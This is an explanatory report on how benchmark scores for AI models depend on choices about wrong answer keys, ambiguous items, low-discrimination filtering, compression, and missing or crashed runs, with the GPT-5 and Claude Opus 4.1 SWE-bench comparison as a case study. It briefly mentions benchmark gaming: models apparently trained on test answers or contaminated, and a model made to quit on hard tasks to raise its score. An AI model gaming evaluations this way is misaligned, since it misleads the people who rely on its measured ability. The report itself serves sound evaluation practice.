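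These figures depend on the judgement of another AI model, GPT-5.4, which classified the items after reading other models' arguments for and against each key. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, although removing it barely changed the ranking of suspect items. A bias shared by the whole panel could still affect both the flags and the verdicts. A simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models missed the key, reached 91.5% on the top 200, so most of the information comes from strong models' disagreement with the key.

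The method also needs a large panel of models. Among the 100 most suspect items, precision was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. Even with a large panel, the method can't find a wrong answer key that every model matches, because its first step removes such items.

#### When a correct item looks like an error

The method relies on stronger models being more likely to be right. It fails when weak models guess and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong answer. Land and Bikel found this pattern in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that independent experts had validated. The method flagged six of the 165 questions, even though the researchers treated all the answer keys as correct.

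A model with unusual strengths is especially likely to lose points it earned. Suppose a chemistry model has a low average score but is the only one to solve a hard chemistry question. The answer key then looks wrong, because the strong models all disagree with it and a weaker model matches it. If a maintainer drops the question without checking it, the chemistry model loses a point it earned. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to share wrong answers, which makes this risk more serious. Land and Bikel therefore describe the flagged items as "a review queue and not a relabeling".

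Agreeing with many wrong answer keys can also be a sign that a model trained on the benchmark's answers, or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the suspect keys on benchmarks that test this skill, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel could not tell which explanation applied, but dropping the suspect items would lower this model's score far more than its peers' scores.

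### Wrong keys and real disagreement

Informed reviewers who check an item should agree on the right answer if the key is simply wrong, but they may reasonably disagree if the item is ambiguous. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of MMLU questions have errors, including 1.4% with a wrong key and 1.5% with more than one correct answer. Most of the remaining errors are unclear questions or options.

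Reviewers agree more about which questions are faulty in some subjects than in others. Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.64 in human sexuality. A reviewer's decision to drop a question is therefore more open to challenge in subjects with lower agreement.

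Some items are ambiguous because they leave out an assumption. MMLU's professional law questions assume US law without always stating it, and 11 of the 100 sampled had more than one correct answer. Other items are ambiguous because the evidence conflicts. For a question about perceived corruption among Ethiopian political parties in 2013, one reputable source supported the answer key and another conflicted with it.

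Ambiguous items are sometimes close to what a test is meant to measure. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a re-test of models on altered maths problems, excluded several items because an added detail might change the answer. In one, reviewers of a basketball game had reclassified three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers. Adjusting the total is reasonable, and so is assuming that the problem already includes the correction. Dropping the item avoids penalising either answer, but the test then covers fewer cases where a model must decide whether a detail matters.

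Dropping every disputed item can narrow a test in the same way. A law test without them measures knowledge of settled law and is less likely to reveal that a model handles unsettled questions well. Its scores may be more reliable than the original test's but less useful to someone who wants help with difficult cases.

### Correcting, accepting several answers, or dropping

An evaluator can repair or drop an ambiguous or mislabelled item. "Repair" means correcting the key if it is wrong and accepting both answers if two are defensible. The table shows how many items each choice adds to A's lead over B.

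| Fault | A's answer | B's answer | Leave as is | Repair | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | Right | Matches the key | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong key | Right | Another wrong answer | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Two defensible answers | Matches the key | The other defensible answer | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two defensible answers | The one not in the key | Wrong | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Dropping a faulty item removes the unfair result but also discards any real difference the item would show between the models. Repairing the item keeps that difference, so repair is usually better when the evaluator knows the right answer. If a question is missing information, it may have no right answer, and the evaluator can then only drop it or write a new one.

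Corrections can introduce errors too. Vendrow and colleagues compared their work with MMLU-Redux on 100 shared maths questions and disagreed on one, where a reviewer for MMLU-Redux had changed a correct answer key to a wrong one. Faster reviewing may introduce more errors. In the ImageNet study, online workers spent about five seconds on each photograph, while experts spent 67 seconds. The workers chose a replacement label for 25% of the flagged photographs and the experts for 18%, partly because the experts more often decided that neither label fitted.

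Accepting several answers keeps ambiguous items in the test and can still raise scores, as the wider numerical ranges in SimpleQA Verified did. Vendrow and colleagues replaced single answers to reading-comprehension questions with lists. For example, they added "Salma Hayek" where the answer key had only "Salma Hayek Pinault". They built the lists mainly by checking models' answers that did not match the key and adding the valid ones, along with other variants they thought of. A later model may give a valid answer that is not on the list, so anyone who adds a model to the comparison needs to check its unmatched answers too.

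## What happens when items that do not separate the models are dropped?

Dropping items that do not separate the models makes a test cheaper to run and usually preserves the broad ranking. But evaluators judge items partly by whether stronger models do better on them, so the filter can also remove evidence against the ranking they started with. This can most disadvantage a model that is weak overall but unusually good at something.

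Items that every compared model fails cause little trouble, because the models do not differ on them. The difficult cases are items on which the models do differ, but their results are only weakly related to overall ability or negatively related to it.

### What item discrimination measures

Besides the simple correlation with total scores, evaluators can measure discrimination with item response theory, which Land and Bikel used to find wrong keys. The two-parameter version leaves out the floor and ceiling in their formula, so the probability that a model solves an item is

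P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success on that item.

Suppose two models with abilities of 0.5 and −0.5 attempt an item with difficulty 0. If the item's discrimination, a, is 2, their chances of success are 73% and 27%. If a is 0.5, the chances are 56% and 44%. If a is 0, both are 50%, so their results on the item can't indicate which model is better. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that low discrimination means even some high-ability models failed the item.

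Evaluators keep items with high discrimination because a test then needs fewer items. Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely an answer lets them estimate a model's ability, equals a²P(1 − P) in this formula. When difficulty matches ability, one item with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as 16 items with a discrimination of 0.5.

The formula also makes the strong assumption that models rank in the same order on every item, so a model with higher ability is predicted to do better on all of them, as Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. Real models often don't fit this pattern. Luo and colleagues studied 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. A small model based on Microsoft's Phi-3 solved 3,253 items, and a much larger DeepSeek model solved 3,239. The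 Phi model solved 1,086 items that the DeepSeek model missed, and the DeepSeek model solved 1,072 that the Phi model missed. A single ability score treats about half of these 2,158 disagreements as noise, whichever model it places higher.

### Compressing a benchmark to 100 items

Benchmark compression uses a small part of a test to estimate the result of the whole. An influential early example is by Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, who reduced MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100. Their method has four steps:

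1. Fit an item response model to the results of earlier models, which gives each item a set of numbers for its difficulty and the abilities it requires.
2. Sort the items into 100 clusters with similar numbers, and choose the item nearest the centre of each cluster.
3. Run the new model on those 100 items, and weight each result by the size of its cluster.
4. Combine the weighted score with the item response model's predictions for the items the new model did not attempt.

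Polo and colleagues had results for 395 models. They used three quarters of the models to build the small test, then predicted the full scores of the rest. On MMLU, the predictions were off by about two percentage points on average and, with one exception, by no more than four. A simple random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 3.5 points on average for a model that scores 75%.

This method keeps a representative item even from clusters of easy or weakly discriminating items, so it is meant to reproduce the original score. If only the most discriminating items are kept, there is no reason to expect the percentage correct on them to match that score.

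Even an accurate compression preserves scores better than it preserves the order of closely ranked models. An average error of two points is small on a 100-point scale, but many leaderboard gaps are much smaller. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on the subject in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and concluded that no compression ratio is safe for all benchmarks, and that a subset can keep the overall ranking while reversing the order of models with close scores. They advise leaving a comparison unresolved when the remaining items cannot reliably separate two models.

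Compression also relies on new models succeeding and failing in the same patterns as old ones. Polo and colleagues tested this with 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance. The four-step method did only slightly worse on these models, but a simpler version, which clustered items by which models had solved them, declined more. The researchers expected larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones, and recommended updating the chosen items regularly. More elaborate selection may not be worth the effort, since the studies reviewed in *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found random sampling competitive.

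Ling and colleagues distinguish compressing a benchmark from repairing it. Compression succeeds if the shorter test gives the same result as the full one. Repair removes items because they seem to measure the wrong thing, so a different result may be correct, but evaluators then have to validate the repaired test as a new benchmark. Dropping items with low discrimination is often presented as compression when it is closer to repair.

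### How a ranking can confirm itself

An item's discrimination depends on which models count as strong, and evaluators usually judge that by scores on the same test. The invented example below shows the effect for four models on a 100-item test. The last column gives the correlation between success on each kind of item and the models' total scores.

| Who solves the item | Items | Discrimination |
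|---|---|---|
| All four models | 24 | None (no difference) |
| A and B | 22 | 0.96 |
| A only | 10 | 0.77 |
| A, B and D, but not C | 14 | 0.46 |
| C only | 18 | −0.46 |
| No model | 12 | None (no difference) |

Model A scores 70%, B 60%, C 42% and D 38% on 100 items. An evaluator drops the 18 items with negative discrimination because it seems wrong that the top two models fail items that a much weaker one solves. On the remaining 82 items, A scores 85%, B 73%, D 46% and C 29%, so C falls from third place to last.

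The filter keeps items that only C fails, which have a discrimination of 0.46, and drops items that only C passes, which have a discrimination of −0.46. If the evaluator recalculates discrimination after filtering, it rises to 0.77 for the 14 items that only C fails, so they look even better. The new ranking seems well supported because the evaluator has removed most of the evidence against it.

The table doesn't show whether this is a mistake. C may have a real speciality, like the chemistry model described earlier, or its answers may match 18 wrong answer keys. Someone has to read the items to find out.

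The same process can make a lead look more certain than it is. In the earlier 500-item example, A alone solved 35 items and B alone solved 25, which gave a p-value of 0.20. Suppose a panel of models ranks A above B, and the filter therefore removes ten of the items that only B solved. The split becomes 35 to 15, and the p-value falls to 0.005. The usual significance test is no longer valid because the filter removed items that only B solved but none that only A solved.

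Some evaluators calculate discrimination on a separate group of models, so that a model's score doesn't directly affect which items are kept. This doesn't help a model whose strengths are rare in that group.

### A fifth of MMLU with no weight

A statistical model can in effect filter out items without anyone deleting them. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects. They estimated each model's ability in each subject and an overall ability based on all subjects. Their method does not allow negative discrimination, so an item that weaker models solve more often than stronger ones gets a discrimination of zero and does not affect the estimated abilities.

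Filtering removed 2,589 items, or 19.6% of the test. Some models that had done unusually well on those items moved down the ranking, and models whose successes fitted the general pattern moved up. The new ranking was still close to the ranking by average score, with a correlation of 0.958 and 19 of the top 20 models in common. The clearest differences were among models ranked between the top 10% and the middle of the table.

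A second calculation, in which Xie and colleagues forced all 56 subjects to share a single ranking of the models, had a far larger effect. The proportion of items with zero discrimination rose to 30.0%. Compared with the first method, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places, and their median rank dropped from 234th to 1,399th. The models that fell furthest had done particularly well on the items that lost their weight, especially in moral scenarios, professional law and elementary mathematics. Both calculations used the same answers, but the second changed the ranking that items had to agree with.

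The panel was also narrow. About 98% of the 4,272 models were community variants, mostly built on a fairly small set of related models, so the response patterns of a few model families largely determined which successes looked normal.

### When unusual success is not ability

There are good reasons to distrust a weak model's success on items that strong models fail. One is contamination: the weak model may have memorised those items in training, and giving them no weight removes points it did not earn.

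The MMLU results offer little support for this defence. Xie and colleagues mention contamination only when discussing a series of models whose names begin with AA05161. Users had questioned these models' unusually high scores on the leaderboard's forum, but Xie and colleagues set the matter aside. Models from the series took 17 of the top 20 places in their main ranking and also led the ranking by average score, so the zero weights did not push them down. A model that has memorised most of a test looks very able, so the items it solves appear to discriminate well.

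They did fall in the single shared ranking, to places between 33rd and 854th, but Alibaba's Qwen2-72B also fell, from 17th to 734th. Such a fall is therefore poor evidence of cheating, and right and wrong answers alone aren't enough to tell which models had seen the questions.

Wrong answer keys are a better explanation for many of the zero-weight items. Models answered these items correctly 17.1% of the time on average, compared with 64.5% for the other items. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the models were favoring other answers over the listed one. The items were especially common in virology, where Gema and colleagues had found the most faults. But they were also common in abstract algebra and formal logic, where a tempting wrong answer could produce the same pattern.

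A habit of giving one answer can also look like a special skill. In one BBH task, Luo and colleagues found a model that got all 122 items right when the correct answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong when it was "No", as a model that always says "Yes" would. Dropping the "Yes" items would be a poor remedy, because such a model would then fail every remaining item and one that always says "No" would get them all right. Scoring both groups together avoids mistaking the habit for either skill or ignorance.

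### Choosing items with a different model family

In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an item's discrimination depends on the models used to measure it. They used six benchmarks and three groups of six models: one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, one from the older Qwen2.5 family, and one mixed. They ranked the models in each group by accuracy, asked each question 20 times, and recorded where in the ranking models began to succeed. They flagged an item for review if weaker models beat stronger ones on it by more than chance could easily explain.

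The share of items flagged, and therefore lost if an evaluator dropped them all, depended heavily on the group of models. On GSM8K, it was 3.8% with Qwen2.5, 8.9% with Qwen3 and 28.1% with the mixed models.

Some of the flagged items were clearly faulty. One GSM8K question asks how many reports a man staples between 8:00 AM and 11:00 PM, but the listed answer is correct only if he stops at 11:00 AM. A small Qwen3 model gave that answer, 360, in 19 of 20 attempts. Three larger ones gave the right answer, 1,800, every time and got no credit. An MMLU question lists "irrelevant conclusion" and "ignoratio elenchi", two names for the same fallacy, as separate options, and only the first is marked correct. These examples justify using the flags to find items worth reading. But Hu and colleagues give one example per benchmark, which doesn't show how many flagged items are faulty, and they say that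 the flags do not confirm a defect.

They then used each group to choose 100-item subsets, favouring items on which success rose sharply with ability. The table shows how closely the Qwen3 models' ranking on the subsets matched their ranking on the full MATH benchmark, where 1 means the same order.

| Models used to choose the items | Agreement with Qwen3's full ranking on MATH |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.000 |
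| Qwen2.5 | 0.753 |
| Mixed families | 0.720 |

The lower figures on MATH may reflect near-ties that no 100-item test could separate, rather than a serious failure to transfer. Two pairs of Qwen3 models had almost the same score. One pair scored 86.00% and 85.86%, a difference of seven questions in 5,000, and the other scored 88.12% and 88.10%, a difference of one. Reversing just those two pairs gives an agreement of 0.733. On MMLU, GPQA and TriviaQA, the subsets chosen with other models agreed almost perfectly with the full ranking.

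The perfect score is the more suspicious result because a one-question lead in 5,000 is almost no evidence that one model is better, yet the subsets chosen with Qwen3 reproduced that lead in every run. This was possible because Hu and colleagues had chosen the items to fit the ranking of those same models, including the differences due to chance.

Selecting items also widened the gaps between models. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, stronger models led their weaker neighbours by about six times as much on the subsets chosen with Qwen3 as on the full test, and by about three times as much on the subsets chosen with the mixed group. Part of the extra separation therefore came from matching the items to the models being compared.

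### Items that change with the test setup

Items that separate models may have another weakness. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested whether small changes in how a question is asked affect these items. The study ran 12 open-weight models (3 to 70 billion parameters) on 3,679 multiple-choice items from four benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC.

Each model answered every item under 26 configurations. Twenty-four combined four prompt formats with six orders of the answer options, and the model wrote the letter or number of the option it chose. In the other two, the evaluator calculated how likely the model was to produce the text of each option and took the most likely one as the model's answer. Parupudi considered all 26 defensible. An item was config-fragile for a model if the model got it right under some configurations and wrong under others.

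Scores varied widely across configurations. The model gemma4-31b scored 88% on the reference configuration and 31% on its worst. It came first in 16 configurations, including all 12 that used plain or bracketed letters, while qwen3-14b came first in eight, including all six that labelled the options with numbers. Most of these wins were by more than 90 items, so they reflect real differences in how the models handle each format. Two other models won one configuration each, by one item and three items.

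Parupudi then took each pair of neighbours in the reference ranking and split the gap between them into the part from items that both models answered stably and the part from the remaining, config-fragile items. In the ten of 11 pairs that had a gap, config-fragile items accounted for 95.7% of it on average. On the stable items, five of the 11 pairs had identical results, four differed on a single item, and two had differences that cancelled out.

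#### A severe filter of its own

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because stability under all 26 configurations is a very strict requirement. If a model had a 95% chance of answering an item correctly under each configuration, independently of the others, the item would still count as fragile about 74% of the time. Only 72 to 336 items per pair (2% to 9% of the total) were stable for both models.

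The requirement also removes nearly all discordant items, the ones on which two models differ, so the models will look tied. An item counts toward a stable lead only if the first model gets it right in all 26 configurations and the second gets it wrong in all 26. A model that handles even one format badly will get almost no items right in all 26. No model answered more than 21.5% of the items correctly in every configuration, and gemma4-31b answered about 4%.

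The study is strong evidence that a ranking from one configuration may not hold in another. It is only weak evidence that models ranked next to each other are equally able, which Parupudi explicitly does not claim. Parupudi also notes that the effect would be smaller for a reader who rejects the two likelihood configurations. An evaluator who wants a ranking that depends less on the configuration could average each model's results across configurations, which keeps every item in the test.

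#### Are discriminating items more fragile?

The 100 most discriminating items were config-fragile for 96% of the models on average, compared with 85% for all items. Across the whole set, discrimination and fragility had a real but modest correlation of 0.28. One possible reason comes from item response theory. An item gives the most information about a model that has an even chance of solving it, and a small change in wording can also most easily change that model's answer. Some fragility may therefore come with any item that separates close models, and doesn't mean the item is faulty.

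Parupudi also counted how many different models could come first if the evaluator chose the configuration. The number was four on the full set, 5.1 on average with 100 random items, and 5.7 with the 100 most discriminating items. Most of the increase came from using fewer items. These results apply to methods that keep the most discriminating items, and less directly to *tinyBenchmarks*, which keeps representative ones.

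A rule that sounds precise can hide a choice. Parupudi measured discrimination with only 12 models, so many items had exactly the same value. Only 36 items were clearly in the top 100, and 102 were tied for the other 64 places. Depending on how Parupudi broke the tie, between four and seven models could come first. An evaluator who reports keeping "the 100 most discriminating items" may have picked nearly two thirds of them by the order of rows in a file.

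### Dropping ties and easy prompts from votes

On voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, a vote for a tie or for "both bad" is the equivalent of an item that doesn't separate the models. If two models are compared only with each other, dropping ties can't change which is ahead, because a tie favours neither.

Dropping items that do not separate the models, such as tied votes, can change the order when models are ranked by their results against others. Suppose A and B each face a third model in 100 votes, and a tie counts as half a win. A wins 52, loses 40 and ties 8, for a score of 56%. B wins 30, loses 20 and ties 50, for a score of 55%. Without the ties, A has 52 wins in 92 votes (56.5%) and B has 30 in 50 (60%), so B moves ahead. A wins more often but B loses less often, so their order depends on whether ties count. Either rule is defensible, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing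 which model it helps.

Unlike an ordinary tie, a "both bad" vote shows that neither answer was good enough. If people cast these votes mostly on difficult prompts, dropping them shifts the comparison towards easier ones.

Dropping easy prompts shifts it the other way, and it also removes decisive votes. People can strongly prefer one of two correct answers to a simple question, perhaps because it is clearer or shorter, so an easy prompt can still separate the models. A ranking on hard prompts therefore measures something different from a ranking on all prompts. Chatbot Arena introduced a "hard prompts" category in 2024. Publishing such a category alongside the overall ranking lets readers see which models change places, but replacing the overall ranking with it would hide the filter's effect.

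## What happens when items are dropped because they could not be run?

Leaving out items that won't run is often reasonable, but it makes a close comparison unreliable if the other model's score covers the whole test. The August 2025 comparison between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had this problem. Deciding whether to drop an item is harder when it runs for one model but crashes for another, because the evaluator has to decide whether the model or the test setup was at fault.

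### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1

Two announcements in the same week reported nearly equal scores on SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task coding test. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reported 74.5% for that model on August 5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on August 7 and called it a new state of the art.

Anthropic's score covered all 500 tasks and OpenAI's covered 477. OpenAI's launch post disclosed the subset, and a companion post, *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), listed the 23 omitted tasks by name. Anthropic's announcement also noted that OpenAI's scores used a subset. But anyone who saw only the two percentages would have concluded that GPT-5 was 0.4 points ahead.

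GPT-5's score equals about 357.3 solved tasks and Opus 4.1's about 372.5. Neither is a whole number, so both scores are probably averages over several runs. The table shows what each model could have scored if both companies had used the same tasks.

| Tasks compared | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 74.9% of 477 | 74.5% of 500 | +0.4 |
| All 500 | 71.5% to 76.1% | 74.5% | −3.0 to +1.6 |
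| The shared 477 | 74.9% | 73.3% to 78.1% | −3.2 to +1.6 |

The published scores don't show which model is ahead, either on all 500 tasks or on the 477 that both models ran. Opus 4.1's total was 15.2 tasks higher than GPT-5's, so GPT-5 would lead on all 500 only if it solved at least 16 of the 23 tasks omitted from its run. On the shared 477, GPT-5 would lead only if Opus 4.1 had solved at least 16 of those 23, because removing them would then lower Opus 4.1's total by more than 15.2.

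OpenAI had handled this better four months earlier, when *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* omitted the same 23 tasks and reported 54.6%, but added that the score would be 52.1% if the omitted tasks counted as failures. The GPT-5 posts didn't give the equivalent figure, which would have been about 71.5%, three points below Opus 4.1.

### GPT-5's score on all 500 tasks

In September, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) said the company had fixed the problem and now reported results on all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* reported new scores of 72.8% for GPT-5 and 74.5% for GPT-5-Codex, a version specialised for programming. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) confirms the 72.8%, which is 364 tasks, in a table labelled "all 500 problems".

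When both models are scored on the same 500 tasks, Opus 4.1 leads by 1.7 points, which reverses the published order. But this lead is also weak evidence that Opus 4.1 is better. By Wang's rule of thumb, two models at this level would have different results on about 97 of the 500 tasks, so a lead of 8.5 tasks gives a McNemar p-value of about 0.39.

The new score also suggests that GPT-5 solved only about 7 of the 23 omitted tasks, assuming it did equally well on the other 477 both times. If Opus 4.1 also solved about 7, it scored 76.6% on the shared 477 and was ahead of GPT-5 there too. If Opus 4.1 solved the omitted tasks at its usual rate, about 17 of the 23, GPT-5 kept its 0.4-point lead on the shared set.

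The evidence favours the first possibility only weakly, because OpenAI may have changed more than the number of tasks. In August it gave GPT-5 a short prompt that emphasised checking solutions thoroughly. The November post doesn't mention that prompt, and describes a harness (the software through which a model reads and edits the code) with a particular file-editing tool. A change of prompt, or ordinary variation between runs, could easily account for a difference of a few tasks.

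#### Could public results settle it?

Item-level results from the original runs would show which model led on the shared 477 tasks, but neither announcement includes them. The AIMS lab at Stanford University has released item-level results for 134 systems on all 500 tasks. These results can show how omitting the 23 tasks affects the ranking of those systems, but not which tasks Opus 4.1 solved in Anthropic's own runs.

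Other independent runs don't settle it either. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used Epoch AI's runs of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the predecessor of Opus 4.1. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark* reported 68.8% for GPT-5 and 65.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 on all 500 tasks, but did not report a result for Opus 4.1.

### Was the comparison fair?

There is no sign that OpenAI chose which 23 tasks to omit in order to put GPT-5 ahead. It had used the same list in April, before either model was released. It also applied the list to all its own models, so GPT-5's 5.8-point lead over o3 was measured on the same tasks. Only GPT-5 had the extra prompt, but OpenAI reported that the prompt did not help o3. OpenAI also disclosed the omission and fixed it within six weeks.

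Anthropic's score involved choices too. The company reported the higher of the scores with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. On SWE-bench Verified, the score without it was higher. Opus 4.1 also had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

OpenAI's comparison is open to objection because a state-of-the-art claim covers other companies' models, and Anthropic's score came from a different set of items. OpenAI also kept using the old figure after the repair, writing in February 2026 that the benchmark's record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, a gain of 6.0 points. If the later score covers all 500 tasks, the gain over GPT-5's 72.8% is 8.1 points.

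#### Two descriptions of the same tasks

OpenAI described the 23 tasks in two ways in the same post. In a footnote, it wrote that the problems "could not run on our infrastructure", but beside a chart it wrote that their solutions "did not reliably pass". These can mean different things, because a task that can't run gives no information about any model, while one whose correct solution passes only some of the time gives noisy information, and a model could still earn the point on a lucky run.

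The second description is also ambiguous about whose solutions failed. If OpenAI meant the original human fixes, it could have identified the faulty tasks without looking at any model's answers. If it meant models' solutions, the filter would have removed tasks that OpenAI's models tended to fail. In the launch post, OpenAI says it had "validated" the remaining tasks on its infrastructure, which suggests it meant the human fixes, but none of the posts describes the check.

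#### Differences in setup

A gap of 0.4 points between two companies' own tests would mean little even if both used identical items, because scores also depend on the testing setup. GPT-5 scored 72.8% in OpenAI's setup and 68.8% in Vals AI's, both on all 500 tasks.

A different setup can reverse a much larger gap, as happened with a newer pair of models. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), tested models on a harder set of 731 coding tasks. The companies' own scores put GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4%. When CAIS ran both models in the same simple harness, Opus 4.6 led by 56.7% to 50.5%. Missing items are therefore only one thing to check when comparing published scores, though they are among the easiest to fix.

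### Other evaluators' exclusions

Like OpenAI, Epoch AI and Anthropic have left tasks out. Epoch AI excluded 16, and it reports that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet before moving to all 500 for later models. The official SWE-bench leaderboard lists 500 tasks for its default view, in which every model uses the same environment.

| Evaluator | Tasks scored | Tasks omitted | Largest possible effect on a score |
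|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 in August 2025 | 477 | 23 | 4.6 points |
| Epoch AI | 484 | 16 | 3.2 points |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 | 2.2 points |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 models | 500 | 0 | None |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which a model solves everything in the reduced set and would have failed everything left out. Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect from its own exclusions, because at least one run on the official leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 tasks. It also checked one model, GPT-5 Mini, and found that removing the 16 tasks would change its leaderboard score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Those figures imply that the model solved about ten of the 16, close to its usual rate.

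This is good evidence that Epoch AI's exclusions barely affect GPT-5 Mini's score. It doesn't show that the exclusions affect every model equally, and it doesn't apply to OpenAI's 23 tasks, on which GPT-5 seems to have done much worse than usual. Publishing the same check for every compared model would take little extra work wherever full results exist.

### Was it the model or the test?

The 23 tasks were missing for all of OpenAI's models. More often, a run breaks off for one model and not for another.

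The most useful check is to run the reference solution, the human fix that comes with the task. If it fails in the evaluator's setup, the setup is at fault, and the evaluator can drop the task for every model without looking at their results. Running it several times also catches tests that pass only some of the time. But a reference solution that passes doesn't prove that the model was at fault, because the setup can also interfere with the exploring and testing a model has to do before it writes a fix.

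#### Timeouts

Whether a task times out depends on both the model's speed and the evaluator's time limit. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5 took about 39 minutes per task and Claude Sonnet 4 took about 7. A 30-minute limit would have stopped GPT-5 on many tasks and Sonnet 4 on few. CAIS allows 100 minutes per task.

Vals AI sets a limit of 150 steps, which can favour a different model than a time limit would. *Reference Tables*, by the software company nilenso, analyses 1,460 runs on SWE-Bench Pro and reports a median of 78 steps for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 53 for GPT-5. A tight step limit would therefore hurt Sonnet 4.5 more, while a tight time limit could hurt a slow model that takes few steps.

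Some timeouts need not produce a missing result. When a model exceeds Epoch AI's limit on how much text it can process, it has to submit its work as it stands, and the tests grade that work.

#### Crashes

GPT-5 submitted no solution on 107 of the 730 tasks in nilenso's data, and Sonnet 4.5 submitted none on 12. Of GPT-5's 107 runs, 53 ended in an unspecified error, 37 timed out, 9 ran out of room for text, 7 ended because of badly formatted output, and 1 had no recorded reason.

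It's hard to say whether GPT-5 or the harness was at fault for these errors. In 968 steps, GPT-5 called a patching command that the harness did not have. In another 1,125, its commands ended with a stray bracket left over from its tool-calling format. Someone who wants a model that works in any environment would blame GPT-5, while someone who plans to use it with OpenAI's own tools would blame the harness. CAIS found that GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in a plain terminal.

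#### Refusals

How to treat a refusal depends on what the test is for. If the test measures what users will get, a refusal is a failure because the user gets no answer, but if it measures what a model can do, a refusal hides the ability. In a test of factual recall, declining to answer can also be better than giving a wrong answer. Evaluators should therefore record refusals separately from crashes, since rerunning a crashed task may fix it, while rerunning a refused one amounts to repeating the request until the model complies.

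### Three rules for missing results

An evaluator can count a missing result as a failure, drop the item for that model only, or drop it for all models. These rules give quite different results on nilenso's data.

| Rule | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as a failure | 319 of 730 (43.7%) | 265 of 730 (36.3%) |
| Drop for that model only | 319 of 718 (44.4%) | 265 of 623 (42.5%) |
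| Drop for both | 34.7% to 52.2% | 41.4% to 43.4% |

**Counting missing results as failures** favours the model that completes more runs, here Sonnet 4.5, which leads by 7.4 points. It is the right rule when the model causes the failure, and it gives a developer no reason to let a model give up. But it also penalises a model when the harness doesn't suit it.

**Dropping the item for that model only** favours the model with more missing results and shrinks Sonnet 4.5's lead to 1.9 points. A model that tends to crash on hard tasks gets an easier test than its rival. A developer could raise a model's score by having it quit whenever a task looked difficult.

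The same rule reverses the ranking of two models on SimpleQA Verified, where o4-mini gave nearly twice as many correct answers as Claude Sonnet 4 but attempted almost three times as many questions. Scoring each model only on the questions it attempted puts Claude Sonnet 4 ahead, about 37% to 24%. Both results are accurate, but the second doesn't measure how often a user would get a correct answer.

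**Dropping the item for all models** keeps the item sets equal, which makes it the best rule when the setup is at fault. When a model is at fault, the rule still favours that model, because its rival loses credit for every dropped item it solved. The totals in nilenso's tables don't show which of the 107 tasks dropped for GPT-5 Sonnet 4.5 solved, so the third row of the table can give only ranges. GPT-5 would score higher than Sonnet 4.5 only if Sonnet 4.5 had solved at least 55 of those tasks. This rule also makes every score depend on which models are compared, since adding a model that often crashes shrinks the test for the others.

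An evaluator can combine rules. Dropping an item for all models when its reference solution fails, and counting other missing results as failures, would cover most cases. For unclear cases, the evaluator can report bounds.

### How to report bounds

Suppose a test has N items and a model solves s of them, with m results missing. Its score on the whole test must lie between

s / N and (s + m) / N

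The lower bound counts every missing result as a failure, and the upper bound counts every one as a success. For nilenso's data, this gives ranges of 43.7% to 45.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36.3% to 51.0% for GPT-5. The ranges overlap, so either model could have the higher score.

Bounds don't distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones, so it helps to also report how many missing items the trailing model would have to solve to overtake the leader. GPT-5 would need to solve at least 55 of its 107 missing tasks, or 51%, even if Sonnet 4.5 failed all 12 of its own. GPT-5 solved 42.5% of the tasks on which it submitted something, and tasks that end in a timeout are probably harder than average. So Sonnet 4.5 was probably ahead in that harness, though by less than the first rule suggests.

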